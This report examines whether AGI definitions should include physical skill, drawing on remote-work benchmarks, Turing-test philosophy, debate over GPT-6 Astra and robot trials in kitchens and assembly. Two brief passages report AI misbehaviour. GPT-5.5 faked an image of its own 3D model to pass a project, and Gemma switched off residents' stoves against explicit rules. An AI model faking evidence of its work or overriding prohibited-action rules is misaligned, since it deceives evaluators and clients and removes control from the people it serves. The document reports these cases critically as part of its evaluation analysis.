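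To judge a project, evaluators open the AI's files and the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least equally good. Three people judge each result and the majority decides. The automation rate is the percentage of projects that pass. Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but nearly every project failed, and two evaluators who each passed 3% of projects at random would also agree about 94% of the time. The researchers also audited every AI result marked as successful, which is a better safeguard.

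The best system in the first results, the AI agent Manus, completed six of the 240 projects, or 2.5%. Those six were worth $1,720, or 1.2% of the $143,991 that clients would have paid for the full set. Some of the agents' failures were basic, such as corrupted files or an eight-second video when the client wanted eight minutes. Many others happened because the AI couldn't check its own visual work, for example when a house changed appearance from one view to the next. Weak spatial skills can therefore limit an AI even in remote work that involves no physical tasks.

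Scores have since risen quickly:

| Best system | When reported | Automation rate | Projects completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | 15.8% | 38 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Late 2026 | 21.25% | 51 |

The latest figure comes from Scale Labs, which runs the benchmark with the Center for AI Safety. GPT-6 Astra was one project behind, at 20.83%. With only 240 projects, the margin of error for a score of this size is about five percentage points either way, so the two models are effectively tied, though the rise since 2025 is far too large to be due to chance.

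Part of that rise came from better conditions for the AI. Early agents could spend at most $30 on a project, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that by July 2026, testers gave Fable 5 up to $150 and 24 hours, and more than 30 professional applications. A second AI agent criticized each draft, and the first revised it. These conditions are reasonable for testing what AI can do, but a definition based on employers' preferences would also have to compare the AI's cost with the price of the job. Manifold's *What will be the best Remote Labor Index score* requires that the AI cost no more than the human work it replaces.

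The testers also tried replacing the human evaluators with an AI judge, which passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with the humans' 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture that was supposed to show its 3D model of a bathroom. A judge had to open the model to notice the fake. An automated score could therefore have made AI look much closer to meeting a remote-work definition than it was.

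The choice of remote tasks matters just as much. GPT-5.2 matched or beat professionals on 71% of GDPval's tasks but completed only 2.5% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. Most of the difference probably comes from the type of work, since GDPval contains many documents and spreadsheets, while the Index has more design, video and 3D modelling. An AI could therefore do well at one company's remote jobs and fail at another's.

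Mazeika and colleagues warn that even a perfect score would not show that AI could do all remote work, because they left out some kinds of projects. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, make a similar point about both benchmarks, whose tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including the two in the title, on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met Epoch's standard for an employee.

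## Whether general intelligence should require physical competence

Leaving robots out makes a definition of AGI easier to test, but it does not settle whether a machine that cannot clear a table should be called generally intelligent. The disagreement is older than computers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* quotes a passage from René Descartes, who thought people could always recognize a machine because it could not respond sensibly to everything they said or cope with everything that happens in life. He argued that reason is a "universal instrument", whereas a machine would need a separate organ for each kind of action, and nobody could build enough of them.

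In 1950, Alan Turing proposed a test in which a machine tries to pass for a person in a typed conversation. His proposal keeps Descartes' test of speech but drops the test of action.

### Turing's line between body and mind

Turing wrote in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* that his game had the advantage of drawing a fairly sharp line between a person's physical and intellectual capacities. The judge cannot see, hear or touch the players. Turing did not want to penalize a machine for doing badly in a beauty contest, or a person for losing a race against an aeroplane.

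These examples concern looks and speed, which makes the line between physical and intellectual ability seem easier to draw than it is. Folding a fitted sheet takes little strength but requires constant small corrections as the cloth slips. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry defends Turing's game by arguing that a good test only has to ignore irrelevant differences between machines and people. But the two sides disagree about whether skilled movement is irrelevant, and the rules of the game cannot settle that.

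In 1964 Keith Gunderson objected that a machine that wins at conversation has shown only one ability. He compared Turing to a salesman who calls a vacuum cleaner "all-purpose" when all it does is suck up dust. The usual reply is that conversation draws on many abilities, because a judge can ask about arithmetic, politics or the rules of a game. This reply works well for anything a machine can demonstrate by answering questions but poorly for physical skills, since an AI might explain perfectly how to hold a wet plate and still drop it.

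According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Turing thought that passing his test would give good grounds for believing a machine intelligent, but not that every intelligent thing must be able to pass it. The coffee test can likewise be evidence of broad ability in the robots that pass it. A definition of AGI with a physical requirement goes further, because it excludes every system that fails to meet it.

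### Harnad's Total Turing Test

In 1989 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad proposed a "Total Turing Test", in which a machine must respond as a person would to everything people can sense, not only to typed words. To pass, it would have to be a robot that perceives and handles things much as people do. Harnad considered also requiring the machine to match a person down to the molecules of the nervous system, but rejected this because he thought researchers who could build a robot that passed his test would have no problems left to solve in modeling the mind.

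Harnad wanted a robot because he thought words have to be grounded in dealing with things. He compared a program that handles only words to someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, who can look up one definition after another without learning what any of them refers to. Yuan, Huang and colleagues make a similar criticism of language models in *Towards General Embodied Intelligence*. They call the models "fundamentally disembodied" and think this is why the models often struggle to turn an instruction into movements.

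In 1993 Larry Hauser pointed out a difficulty with Harnad's robot test, which is that Harnad thought a machine would probably need full robotic abilities to talk as well as a person. If Harnad was right, any machine that passes the typed test already has those abilities, so the robot test would exclude no additional machines. If he was wrong, a machine can talk as well as a person without them, and the argument from grounding gives little reason to require them. Harnad could reply that such a machine would only seem to understand its words, but the same might be true of a robot that passed his test.

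Current models suggest that Harnad was at least partly wrong. Some can guide a person around an unfamiliar kitchen from photographs, although they have never handled the objects in it. Models also no longer learn from text alone. Yuan and colleagues themselves describe models that take in images, video and speech, which connects words with things without physical contact. But Harnad's prediction about language has not failed outright, because no AI is accepted as having passed a long, adversarial Turing test.

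### Becoming intelligent and counting as intelligent

Harnad's argument combines two claims that people often confuse. One is that a machine needs a body to become intelligent, and the other is that it needs physical skill to count as intelligent.

Whether an AI needs a body to learn is a separate question from whether it must perform physical tasks to count as AGI. An AI might need ten years of training in a robot and then be judged only on work that requires no body, such as preparing tax returns. Another might learn everything from text and video, and its judges could still require it to cook dinner before calling it AGI.

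Experiments can test whether a machine needs a body to learn. Turing doubted that it does. He wrote that a machine could do without legs or eyes, and cited Helen Keller, the deaf and blind author, as an example of how education needs only some means of two-way communication. But Keller learned words through her hands, so her case shows that a learner can do without sight and hearing, but not without touch.

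No experiment can show whether physical skill is needed to count as intelligent, because that depends on what people want the word to cover. This is separate from the claim that machines must learn through a body in order to think well, and the two have different consequences for forecasts. If machines had to learn through a body, slow progress in robotics would also hold back their thinking, so robotics would lag only briefly behind it. If physical skill matters only for the label, thinking can advance far ahead of robotics. AI has become good at desk work with very little experience of operating robots, which fits the second possibility better.

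### The skills of a ten-year-old

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, argued in July 2026 that machines still lack the household skills of a ten-year-old. He went further than Marcus's kitchen test by claiming that this shows the word "general" in AGI is meaningless.

The comparison with a child is effective because nearly everyone acquires these skills without special training. An AI that cannot clear a table lacks an ordinary human ability, whereas most people cannot design a bridge either. In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree*, the computer scientist Toby Walsh makes a similar point about thinking. He is very confident that someone could find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and OpenAI's Astra cannot.

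The best reply is that people also lack some skills that AI has. A ten-year-old cannot check a mathematical proof or write a legal brief, yet nobody concludes that the child's intelligence isn't general. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google whom Musser interviewed, treats generality as separate from level of ability. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow. The first large language models were general even though they were barely articulate, because people could ask them to do an open-ended range of things. On this view, an AI without household skills can still be general, though it is incomplete.

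LeCun's supporters can answer that the missing part is very large, since it includes everything people do with their hands. The reply to LeCun is therefore more convincing to someone who thinks generality is a matter of degree than to someone who defines AGI by the full breadth of human abilities.

### Work, survival and "Physical AGI"

For most of history, people stayed alive mainly by physical work such as growing food, building shelter and carrying water. Today, about 40% of US workers are in occupational groups that are mostly manual, and many others do some manual tasks in their jobs. A definition of general intelligence that excludes physical tasks leaves out much of what people use their abilities for.

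The amount of physical work in the economy does not measure how much intelligence the work takes. A combine harvester has no intelligence, yet it does the work of many farmhands. People also rely on one another's physical work, and a judge who has never grown food is no less intelligent for it.

An AI without a body can rely on people in the same way. Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026) describes an AI that ran a small shop in San Francisco and lost $62,000 in its first four months. It fell behind on the rent and approved staff leave too readily, which were failures of judgement that robotic hands would not have prevented.

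In *Physical AI* (October 2026), the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory defines physical AI as systems that sense their physical surroundings, model them and act on them, using constant feedback to adjust within real-world limits. The feedback matters because each action changes what the system faces next, and some actions, such as dropping a glass, are irreversible. The team calls its ultimate goal "Physical AGI", which it discusses in terms of coping with open-world settings, collaborating with people and "autonomous evolution".

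The team distinguishes physical AI, which has applications in infrastructure and scientific experiments as well as robots, from embodied AI. A system that ran a city's water supply through valves and sensors would seem to fit the definition of physical AI, even though it could not make coffee. Physical AGI is therefore a different standard from the household tests. The separate name also suggests a compromise in which researchers track physical ability as its own milestone and leave it out of the definition of AGI.

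### What people can lose and still be intelligent

A person paralysed from the neck down cannot make coffee but can be as intelligent as anyone else, which suggests that general intelligence does not require physical competence. Defenders of a physical requirement reply that such a person resembles an AI with no robot attached, because a spinal injury cuts the connection between brain and muscles but leaves the brain's ability to plan movements. They argue that an AI that has a good robot and still breaks glasses lacks some of that ability.

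Apraxia, which often follows a stroke, is a closer medical parallel to that problem. People with apraxia have trouble with familiar movements such as using a comb, even though their muscles are strong enough. They may still reason and remember well, and doctors do not take the clumsiness itself as a loss of intelligence. A person therefore doesn't seem to need working muscles, or good control of them, to be intelligent.

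Paralysed people show that intelligence doesn't require physical skill, but the same reasoning would exclude other abilities from a definition of AGI. Musser notes that people with brain damage can lose the ability to speak or understand words and still do mathematics, play chess and compose music. People with severe amnesia are also intelligent, though they cannot form lasting new memories. Yet most definitions of AGI require language, and Hendrycks and colleagues require full marks for storing memories. If a definition could include only abilities that every intelligent person has, it would include very little. A definition of *general* intelligence may reasonably require more than any one person needs to be intelligent.

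### Blaming the hardware

Hendrycks and colleagues left out motor skills to avoid testing actuators and sensors. That reason is sound when a robot has a crude hand or a poor camera, but not when the hardware is good enough and the robot falls short because of how it controls its movements or learns new ones.

The comparison with a human operator can also show roughly how much of the problem is hardware. Suppose a person steering a robot remotely puts away 95 of 100 plates, and an AI using the same robot puts away 60. Even if the hardware caused all five of the operator's failures, it would explain only about five of the AI's 40. The other 35 would be software failures. Yuan and colleagues describe the weaknesses of today's robots largely as software problems, including rigid, task-specific control and limited ability to plan over long periods.

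Supporters of a cognitive-only definition can still make a different argument, that controlling movement isn't part of the mind. Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind disagree, since they count motor control as a cognitive ability. Examiners who worry only about hardware could keep motor skills in the test by giving every AI the same robot and scoring it against a human operator.

### The claims about Astra

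When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to the AGI era. Huxiu reports that when one of them asked whether this was a formal announcement, Brockman replied that the term was no longer tied to OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft and had become more of a mission-level, spiritual concept. Three days later, Jensen Huang of Nvidia posted that "AGI has arrived" and, according to Fortune (2026), said that Astra was trained on 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips.

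The evidence for these claims came from work at a computer. Information Age reports that Brockman emphasized Astra's ability to control a user's computer, which lets it fill out forms and work through spreadsheets very quickly. OpenAI gave examples from game development, electrical engineering and everyday office work.

On 10 September, AGI Society compared Astra with tests that researchers had proposed over the decades. It lists results including 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use. It relied on evidence from earlier GPT models for Turing's game and for the Lovelace Test, in which a machine must create something that its designers cannot explain. The society cautions that nobody has directly evaluated Astra on some other abilities that researchers have proposed as parts of general intelligence.

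None of the Astra scores it lists comes from a robot, so they cannot establish whether Astra would pass a test that needs one. The tests and benchmarks in the comparison differ in this respect:

| Test or benchmark | Does the verdict depend on a robot? |
|---|---|
| Turing's game, Lovelace Test | No |
| ARC-AGI-3 | No, the tasks are on a screen |
| Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks | No, they left out physical tasks |
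| Piaget-MacGyver Room (solving problems with the objects in a room) | Yes, unless the room is simulated |
| Robot student test | Yes, unless the student may attend online |
| Nilsson's employment test | Partly, since eight of his 22 example jobs are plainly manual |
| Wozniak's coffee test | Yes |
| Open X-Embodiment (robot control) | Yes |

It is fair to call Astra untested on the tests that depend on a robot. A developer could connect it to a robot, and it might do the planning well even if another program had to move the arms. But anyone whose definition of AGI includes a physical requirement had no grounds in September for saying that AGI had arrived.

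ARC-AGI-3 comes closest to testing a skill that robots need, which is learning from a few attempts. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the benchmark counts actions to measure how much experience a system needs with an environment. This skill would be even more valuable in a kitchen, where a robot cannot retry with the same egg. But making a move in a game is much easier than cracking an egg, and ARC Prize itself did not claim that Astra was AGI.

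The critics rejected the claim for reasons that a robot making excellent coffee would not have addressed. AGI Society notes that Marcus answered Huang by referring to the ten tasks from the bet with Brundage. Ben Goertzel told Musser that Astra only did things he could do himself, but faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, thinks a truly intelligent system would learn better than people do from much less reading.

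An AI that did every desk job perfectly would satisfy a remote-work definition of AGI but fail Harnad's test, so people could still disagree about whether it was AGI. Huxiu argues that the dispute is itself evidence that AGI has not arrived, because a machine that was AGI would end the argument, but this underestimates how much the definitions differ.

### Choosing a definition for its purpose

One option is to choose the definition to suit the forecast's purpose. Someone who wants to know when AI will take over AI research should leave out physical tasks such as cooking, because researchers do nearly all their work on computers, and waiting for a robot that can cook would make the warning come too late. Research in chemistry or biology is different because somebody has to carry out the experiments, although human technicians could do so on an AI's instructions.

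A government planning for unemployment has to count manual work, weighted by the number of people who do it. The most demanding purpose is to find out when machines could sustain themselves without people, which would require them to mine metals, make chips and repair power lines. The coffee test is a poor guide to that, because industrial machines might keep a power grid running without being able to use a kitchen, and a robot that makes coffee may depend entirely on human mechanics.

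Existing definitions of AGI reflect different purposes. According to Huxiu, OpenAI emphasises economic value, Google DeepMind emphasises a profile of cognitive abilities, Anthropic emphasises speeding up research, and François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, emphasises efficient learning. Of these, economic value gives the clearest reason to include manual labour. Rebecca Johnson, an expert on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, asks why economic value should define general intelligence, since it depends on wages, regulation and what societies choose to reward. Her objection is a good reason not to call an economic milestone "general intelligence", but governments and workers still need to know when AI will reach that milestone.

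The obvious objection is that speakers will choose whatever purpose sets a convenient bar for AGI. Fortune reports that Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI. Huang's announcement also promised 400,000 more GPUs, which Nvidia sells, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). It was his second declaration of the year, and the first had rested on the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw (TechSpot, 2026). OpenAI has an interest too. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", but Walsh replied that the company needs to "achieve" it to keep raising money.

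Sceptics who want to deny that AGI has arrived can add physical tasks to the definition, just as a company that wants to claim AGI can leave them out. Musser observes that the field used to redraw the boundary between people and machines after each advance, as it did with chess and Go.

Publishing the conditions in advance limits this freedom on both sides. Marcus and Brundage did so in their bet. They suggested a budget of about $1 million in computing and ten person-weeks of effort for each task, and left the decision to judges they both accept. Stating a definition's purpose also helps outsiders check it. If a company says its definition is about jobs, they can ask how it counts cleaners and roofers before it announces AGI based on a model tested only on computer tasks.

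## How near robots are to meeting the physical requirements

None of the best-documented robot trials up to early December 2026 fully met the coffee test, the competent-cook criteria or the car-assembly condition. Some came much closer than others, and results have improved quickly since September.

### Coffee in an unfamiliar home

The University of Edinburgh's *Coffee-making robot breaks new ground for AI machines* (2025) describes one of the most complete coffee-making demonstrations. The robot is a single arm with seven joints. After someone tells it what to do, it searches the kitchen for a mug, working out how to open drawers whose mechanisms are new to it. It then measures coffee from a jar and mixes it with water from a kettle. If someone bumps or moves the mug, the robot adjusts.

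Only the drawers were described as unfamiliar. The arm did not have to find the kitchen from the front door, operate a stranger's coffee machine or carry the cup to another room. The university announced the robot without giving a success rate, so the demonstration is evidence that an arm could do the whole sequence, but not of how often it succeeded.

*Elucidating the Design Space of End-to-end Latent Representation Learning* (2026) gives better measurements, for a drinks task. A robot opens a refrigerator, takes out a scoop of ice, empties it into a dispenser, adds water from a kettle and presses a tap to fill a cup with iced tea. Over 20 trials, the tablecloth and surrounding objects changed but the equipment stayed the same. The paper's system lifted out the scoop every time. Its average progress score, which gives credit for partial success, was 61.7%, compared with 56.7% for π0.5, a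 model from the robotics company Physical Intelligence. In one typical failure, the robot added the ice and water but did not press the tap properly, which left the cup empty.

Simulations allow many more attempts. RoboCasa365 is a benchmark of household tasks in simulated kitchens, and the table compares two systems on some of these tasks. *ZimaBlue* (2026) reports a test run by the system's own developers, whereas *LY-GWM-RoboCasa-Human300* (2026) reports one run by the benchmark's maintainers.

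| Simulated task | *ZimaBlue*, 50 attempts | *LY-GWM-RoboCasa-Human300*, 30 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Turn on an electric kettle | 90% | 23% |
| Load a dishwasher | 54% | 23% |
| Boil water in a kettle | 50% | 23% |
| Set up a mug at the coffee machine | 44% | 17% |
| Get toasted bread | 28% | 0% |

On the longer task of preparing coffee, *ZimaBlue* succeeded in 22% of attempts. The benchmark's paper, *RoboCasa365* (2026), reports that an earlier model usually failed because it put the mug in the wrong place under the machine. People do this step with little thought, but the rest of the task depends on it.

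Figure, a humanoid robot maker, tested the other half of the requirement, which is working in a stranger's home. Adcock (2026), its chief executive, announced in September that it had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area. Under the rules described in 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, the robot had to tidy a living room, make a bed and fold towels. Figure had trained it on these three chores elsewhere, but it had never seen the homes, toys, towels or bedding. The robot failed if it left a single toy out of the basket or if a person intervened for safety.

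The robot succeeded in 237 of 420 blind trials, or 56%, according to 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026). A version without the company's large dataset of human behaviour succeeded in only 9%. Figure chose the chores and ran the test itself, but it did report a success rate for the whole set of trials. If the robot had a 56% chance at each chore, and the results were independent, it would complete all three in a given home about 18% of the time:

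0.56^3 ≈ 0.18

That success rate would be too low for housework, but it could be enough for a test that requires only one success. A robot that made coffee as reliably as Figure's robot did these chores would have a 91% chance of at least one success in three attempts. But making coffee is probably harder, because none of the three chores involves anything like pouring boiling water.

Unfamiliar homes also cause mistakes of judgement. *HomeLoop* (2026) tested the language model Gemma on simulated household assistance in ten additional homes. Gemma passed 42% of 174 combinations of home and task, compared with 60% on the same tasks in the main test house. In seven of the eight homes where a resident was cooking, it switched off the stove, which the rules prohibited. It had made no prohibited interventions in the main test.

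### Language models as robot controllers

Until recently, developers usually built capable robots by training a model on recordings of robot movements. They can now also give a general-purpose language model a camera feed and let it write code that moves the robot. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, previewed its tests with physical robot arms, then moved to a simulated humanoid in November.

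The second benchmark, AA-Robotics-Sim, appears in Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026). Each model controls a simulated Unitree G1, a robot with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. The model first gets five practice episodes for a task and may keep only the notes, code and other files it writes. It then makes ten scored attempts, each in a scene with a new room, lighting, layout and details. Full success earns 100 points, partial progress earns fewer, and the final score is the average over ten tasks.

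GPT-6.2 Astra scored 71.0 and succeeded in 61 of its 100 episodes. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 57.5 with 43 successes, and GPT-6.2 Sol scored 53.7 with 41. The results differed greatly from task to task:

| Task | Condition for success | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Walking | Reach the goal without moving a package | Every model, every time |
| Toy piano | Play the given melody | Most models, most of the time; Astra every time |
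| Abacus | Show the correct sum | Astra every time |
| Conveyor | Seat a part fully on a moving cart | Astra every time |
| Dishwasher | Leave one dish in the rack | Five successes in 90 episodes across all models |
| Laundry | Put every piece in the drum | No model got even one piece in |

The other four tasks were placing a box on a shelf, playing a winning chess move, watering plants and completing the last stage of making pour-over coffee. In the coffee task, the robot had to pour at least 150 millilitres through the dripper and spill no more than 5%. Astra's 61 successes included all 40 episodes in the first four rows, but only 21 of the 60 episodes in the remaining tasks.

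The dishwasher result closely matches the AI imagined at the beginning, which could do every desk job but not load a plate. Astra can find a checkmate and add on an abacus, but nearly every attempt by every model to load one dish failed. For a test such as Wozniak's, the walking result is less impressive than it sounds, because a house also has doors, stairs and pets.

Simulation leaves out some real difficulties, but tests on physical robots show a similar weakness. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines results from many robot benchmarks, including RoboDojo-RC, which uses real robots. The best language model fully completed one in ten of RoboDojo-RC's hardest tasks. Each completed task took about 30 minutes and cost $115 in model fees.

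Most of that cost comes from failure. If one attempt in ten succeeds, the figures imply that each attempt takes about three minutes and costs about $11.50:

$115 × 0.1 = $11.50

A model that succeeded nine times out of ten would cost only about $13 per completed task, even if it became no faster or cheaper to run. Higher reliability lowers the cost of each completed task, and an employer comparing a robot with a cleaner would care about both.

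Playground also found that progress has sped up. On the five benchmarks it has tracked since January 2025, the share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% in the year to August 2026, then to 43% in the next three months. Language models now hold the top two places in its ranking, ahead of every system designed for robots. Their coding ability does not fully explain this, because the newest leaders do much better with robots than their coding scores would predict. Playground suggests that AI companies may have begun training language models for robot control, but its data can't confirm that.

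### Cooking in any kitchen

*Tau Robotics humanoid robot cooks its founder a burger* (Edwards, 2026) describes the latest cooking demonstration, a video in which a Tau Robotics humanoid prepares a burger in one continuous take and then cleans up the workspace. The continuous take rules out editing between steps, but the company sped up the video to four times its normal speed. The video, posted by the company's founder, shows one success with one dish. Barnett's question requires many more dishes, in several unfamiliar kitchens, with almost no failures.

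In *Where Autonomy Works*, a February survey of the field for Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) found robots that could make a peanut butter sandwich, cook an omelette or fry shrimp. One called Zippy grilled meat for professional chefs at about 60% of human speed, but people had already peeled and cut its ingredients. Apart from specialized kitchen appliances, no robot had made pasta or a salad. Rivière and Denain placed simple cooking in their lowest category, "early research stage". They wanted a robot that could learn a new recipe from fewer than ten demonstrations, which no system had attempted.

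Their survey predates the autumn's rapid progress, so some of it may be out of date. But the burger only adds another dish. It does not show whether a robot can transfer what it has learned to new recipes and kitchens, which was their main concern. Even in simulation, *ZimaBlue* seared meat in only 16% of attempts. The model in *RoboCasa365* often failed at this task by turning on the wrong burner or putting the pan in the wrong place.

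Mistakes are also harder to correct in cooking. In many other tasks, a robot can try again, for example by picking up an empty mug it has knocked over. A robot that burns an onion often has to restart the dish with new ingredients, and the limit in Barnett's question leaves little time for that.

### Assembling a detailed kit

The results closest to assembling the model car involve single steps of assembly. 机器之心's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026) reports that in September, experimenters connected GPT-6 Astra to robot arms and ran two simple tests 20 times each. Astra put a red block into a bowl 19 times but fitted a round puzzle piece into its recess only twice.

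The instructions for the two tasks are about equally easy to understand. But the robot can drop a block into a bowl from almost any position above it, while it has to get a puzzle piece within a small distance of the right spot and may have to guide it in by touch. Assembling most of the Ferrari kit is more like placing the puzzle piece.

A robot with a low success rate could still build the car, because it can retry failed operations. If the build takes 500 operations, each attempt succeeds 10% of the time, and failed attempts do no damage, the robot would need about 5,000 attempts, or 83 hours at one minute each. But the decals and glued parts would probably not survive that many failed attempts.

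Specialized robots do better at steps their makers have prepared them for, though none of the robots described here had to read a manual or decide what to do next. Rivière and Denain describe a system that plugged in four types of rigid connector with 100% success, though each took 27 seconds. The battery manufacturer CATL claims 99% reliability for humanoids that insert connectors on flexible cables at human speed. Another robot threaded shoelaces through eyelets with 83% success.

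Robots are further from completing whole assemblies. The closest attempt at flat-pack furniture that Rivière and Denain found was a robot at Berkeley that held wooden planks in position while a person did all the screwing. The last plank had special handles for the robot to grip. Rivière and Denain required a robot to build a piece of furniture it had not been trained on, which is stricter than the Ferrari condition.

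Planning an assembly can also be a problem. Princeton University's *AI Agents that Generate Knowledge Must Learn via Interaction* reports that agents based on the strongest language models available in March 2026 struggled with the hard tasks in BuilderBench, a block-building benchmark. The paper suggests that the main obstacle is exploration, both in what the agents try and in what they think of. A printed manual would remove much of that difficulty, because the builder of the Ferrari only has to follow the steps.

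The best recent news for assembly is an improvement in Playground's results on precision tasks. Playground found no measurable progress on these tasks in the year to August 2026. In the following three months, the leading system's odds of outscoring other systems rose 21-fold. That doesn't mean robots became 21 times as likely to finish a precise task, but it suggests that the September puzzle-piece result may already understate what the newest models can do.

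### Manual jobs

Robots can already do some narrow manual jobs. Rivière and Denain report that robots pick and place warehouse items of varying weight and fragility with more than 99% reliability. Amazon's Vulcan does this at close to human speed and calls a person when it can't handle an item. A DYNA Robotics robot folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours without human intervention, with a 99.4% success rate. The company's robots then folded over 200,000 towels for paying customers in three months, and 99% passed quality checks.

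These results come from work in which the objects are similar and the surroundings stay the same. Such work is part of what a hand packer or laundry worker does. The results provide little evidence of how well robots could do the other manual jobs on Nilsson's list, such as roofer's helper or home health aide.

Housekeeping cleaner, the job on that list with the most workers in the earlier table, is a more useful test. Frandino (2026) reports in *Can a humanoid robot clean your house?* that a San Francisco company offers home cleaning by humanoid robots. This is evidence that some customers will try the service, but not that the robots can do a cleaner's whole job. Rivière and Denain describe another company, Loki Robotics, whose machines had worked eight-hour shifts on campuses and in offices for over six months, though people had to steer them remotely in many unusual situations.

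In a discussion published by AIhub (2026), roboticist Joydeep Biswas of the University of Texas at Austin said that humanoid drop-in replacements for people "absolutely" did not exist yet. Biswas argued that wheeled robots are usually better for moving objects because a stable base makes the movements easier to plan. A collection of specialized robots controlled by the same AI could also satisfy an economic definition of AGI, which does not require a single human-shaped machine.

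High reliability matters much more in a job than in a demonstration because the robot has more work to do. Rachman, Lemon and Brady calculate in *What “Safe Robot” Means* (2026) that a robot that acts as intended 99% of the time would still make 100 mistakes in a day of 10,000 movements. Most of a towel-folding robot's mistakes would be crooked towels that a person could refold, but a single mistake by a robot working as a home health aide could result in a fall.

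### Planning or movement

A robot may fail to make coffee because it doesn't know what to do or because it can't physically do it. In the informal experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.5, Phil carried out every movement for the model, which ruled out the second cause. Claude still made mistakes, so planning and perception were a problem in that trial. Phil noticed that it favoured what it had already seen. For example, when looking for the kitchen, it kept returning to doors visible in earlier photographs instead of looking for new ones.

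In the experiment, Phil also did more than carry out Claude's instructions. When Claude told him to turn a knob on the gas stove, he reported that he could hear gas but saw no flame, and Claude immediately told him to turn it off. Claude then wrongly concluded that the stove needed a lighter, when the stove had an ignition button. Later, Claude lost track of which burner the saucepan was on, and Phil moved the pan himself. A robot would have needed to hear the gas and notice the misplaced pan without his help.

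*LLM robots can't pass butter* describes Butter-Bench, a 2025 experiment in which language models steered a robot through household delivery tasks, and people then did the same tasks from a computer with the same controls. No model scored above 40%, while people scored close to 100%, according to the newsletter In the Loop. One model repeatedly drove the robot down a flight of stairs. The hardware was good enough and the robot did not need dexterous hands, so the models' main weakness was in understanding space.

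Planning appears to have improved a lot since then. Some models did better in the later kitchen trials with human hands, and in AA-Robotics-Sim every model walked to its goal in every episode. In tests with more difficult movements, models now tend to fail at the movements rather than at planning. In October 2026, researchers compared four leading language models with specialized robot programs in the RoboColiseum simulation. 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* reports that the language models were well ahead at following instructions and understanding space, but all four were worse than a specialized program at tasks such as opening doors and pouring.

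One failure in that test came partly from a lack of everyday practical knowledge. A model recognized a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly. When the researchers told it to hold the handles, it lifted the pot steadily with both arms, so the arms were already capable of the movement. Problems of this type may be fairly easy to fix, since a developer can provide the missing knowledge in words.

Other failures are harder to explain that way. *Robo-Harness K1* (2026) reports that a language-model agent succeeded in only two of 30 attempts at three coffee-preparation tasks, and failed all ten attempts to press the button on the coffee machine. Pressing a button needs almost no planning, so the agent must have had trouble locating it accurately or moving to it. In Anthropic's Project Fetch experiments with a real robot dog, the latest Claude models also still struggled to move a beach ball precisely.

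Speed is also a problem. When experimenters had Astra steer a four-legged robot's walking directly at 50 commands a second, the robot ran for only five seconds because the model was too slow, 机器之心 reports. Developers usually avoid this by letting the language model choose where the hand should go while a simpler program works out the joint angles. In *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, Toropov (2026) found that a two-armed robot's success depended on how the work was divided between the model and other software. Astra succeeded 90% of the time on a difficult object-selection task when it guided the movements from camera images, compared with 30% for conventional control software. When it could only choose from a list of ready-made movements, it succeeded 25% of the time on an easier version. Toropov's employer, Toloka, ran the test, and each episode cost about $5.

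Feedback during a movement also helps. In RoboColiseum, when the model was no longer told how far its actions had missed their targets, success at following instructions fell from 90% to 80%, and the time needed rose from 32.5 to 58.3 minutes. Even the shorter time exceeds the 20 minutes allowed in Manifold's coffee markets.

Hardware's share of the problem is less certain. Of these tests, only Butter-Bench had a human operator use the same controls, and it did not require dexterous hands. The puzzle-piece result could partly reflect an imprecise arm, and Rachman and colleagues say that robot hands remain far less dexterous than human ones. But people got Loki's robots out of situations that the software could not handle. If they did so by steering the robots, the hardware was good enough in those cases.

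### Which requirement robots may meet first

Making a single documented cup of coffee in an unfamiliar home looks like the requirement closest to being met. Separate robots have made coffee from a jar and a kettle, opened drawers they had not seen before, and succeeded at chores in strangers' homes more than half the time. A company would have to combine these abilities in one machine that could also use an unfamiliar coffeemaker, but it could fail many times if the test required only one success. The full roadmap protocol is somewhat further off because the robot must also hold a conversation at the door and follow the householder's preferences, though language models should make those parts easier than placing the mug.

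Robots will probably build the car next, even though they are currently worse at assembly than at most household chores. The Ferrari condition allows practice on the same kit, special tools and repeated attempts, and requires only one finished car. The main obstacle is controlling small, precise movements in contact with other parts, where progress was slowest until September. A developer that concentrated on this one kit could meet the condition much sooner.

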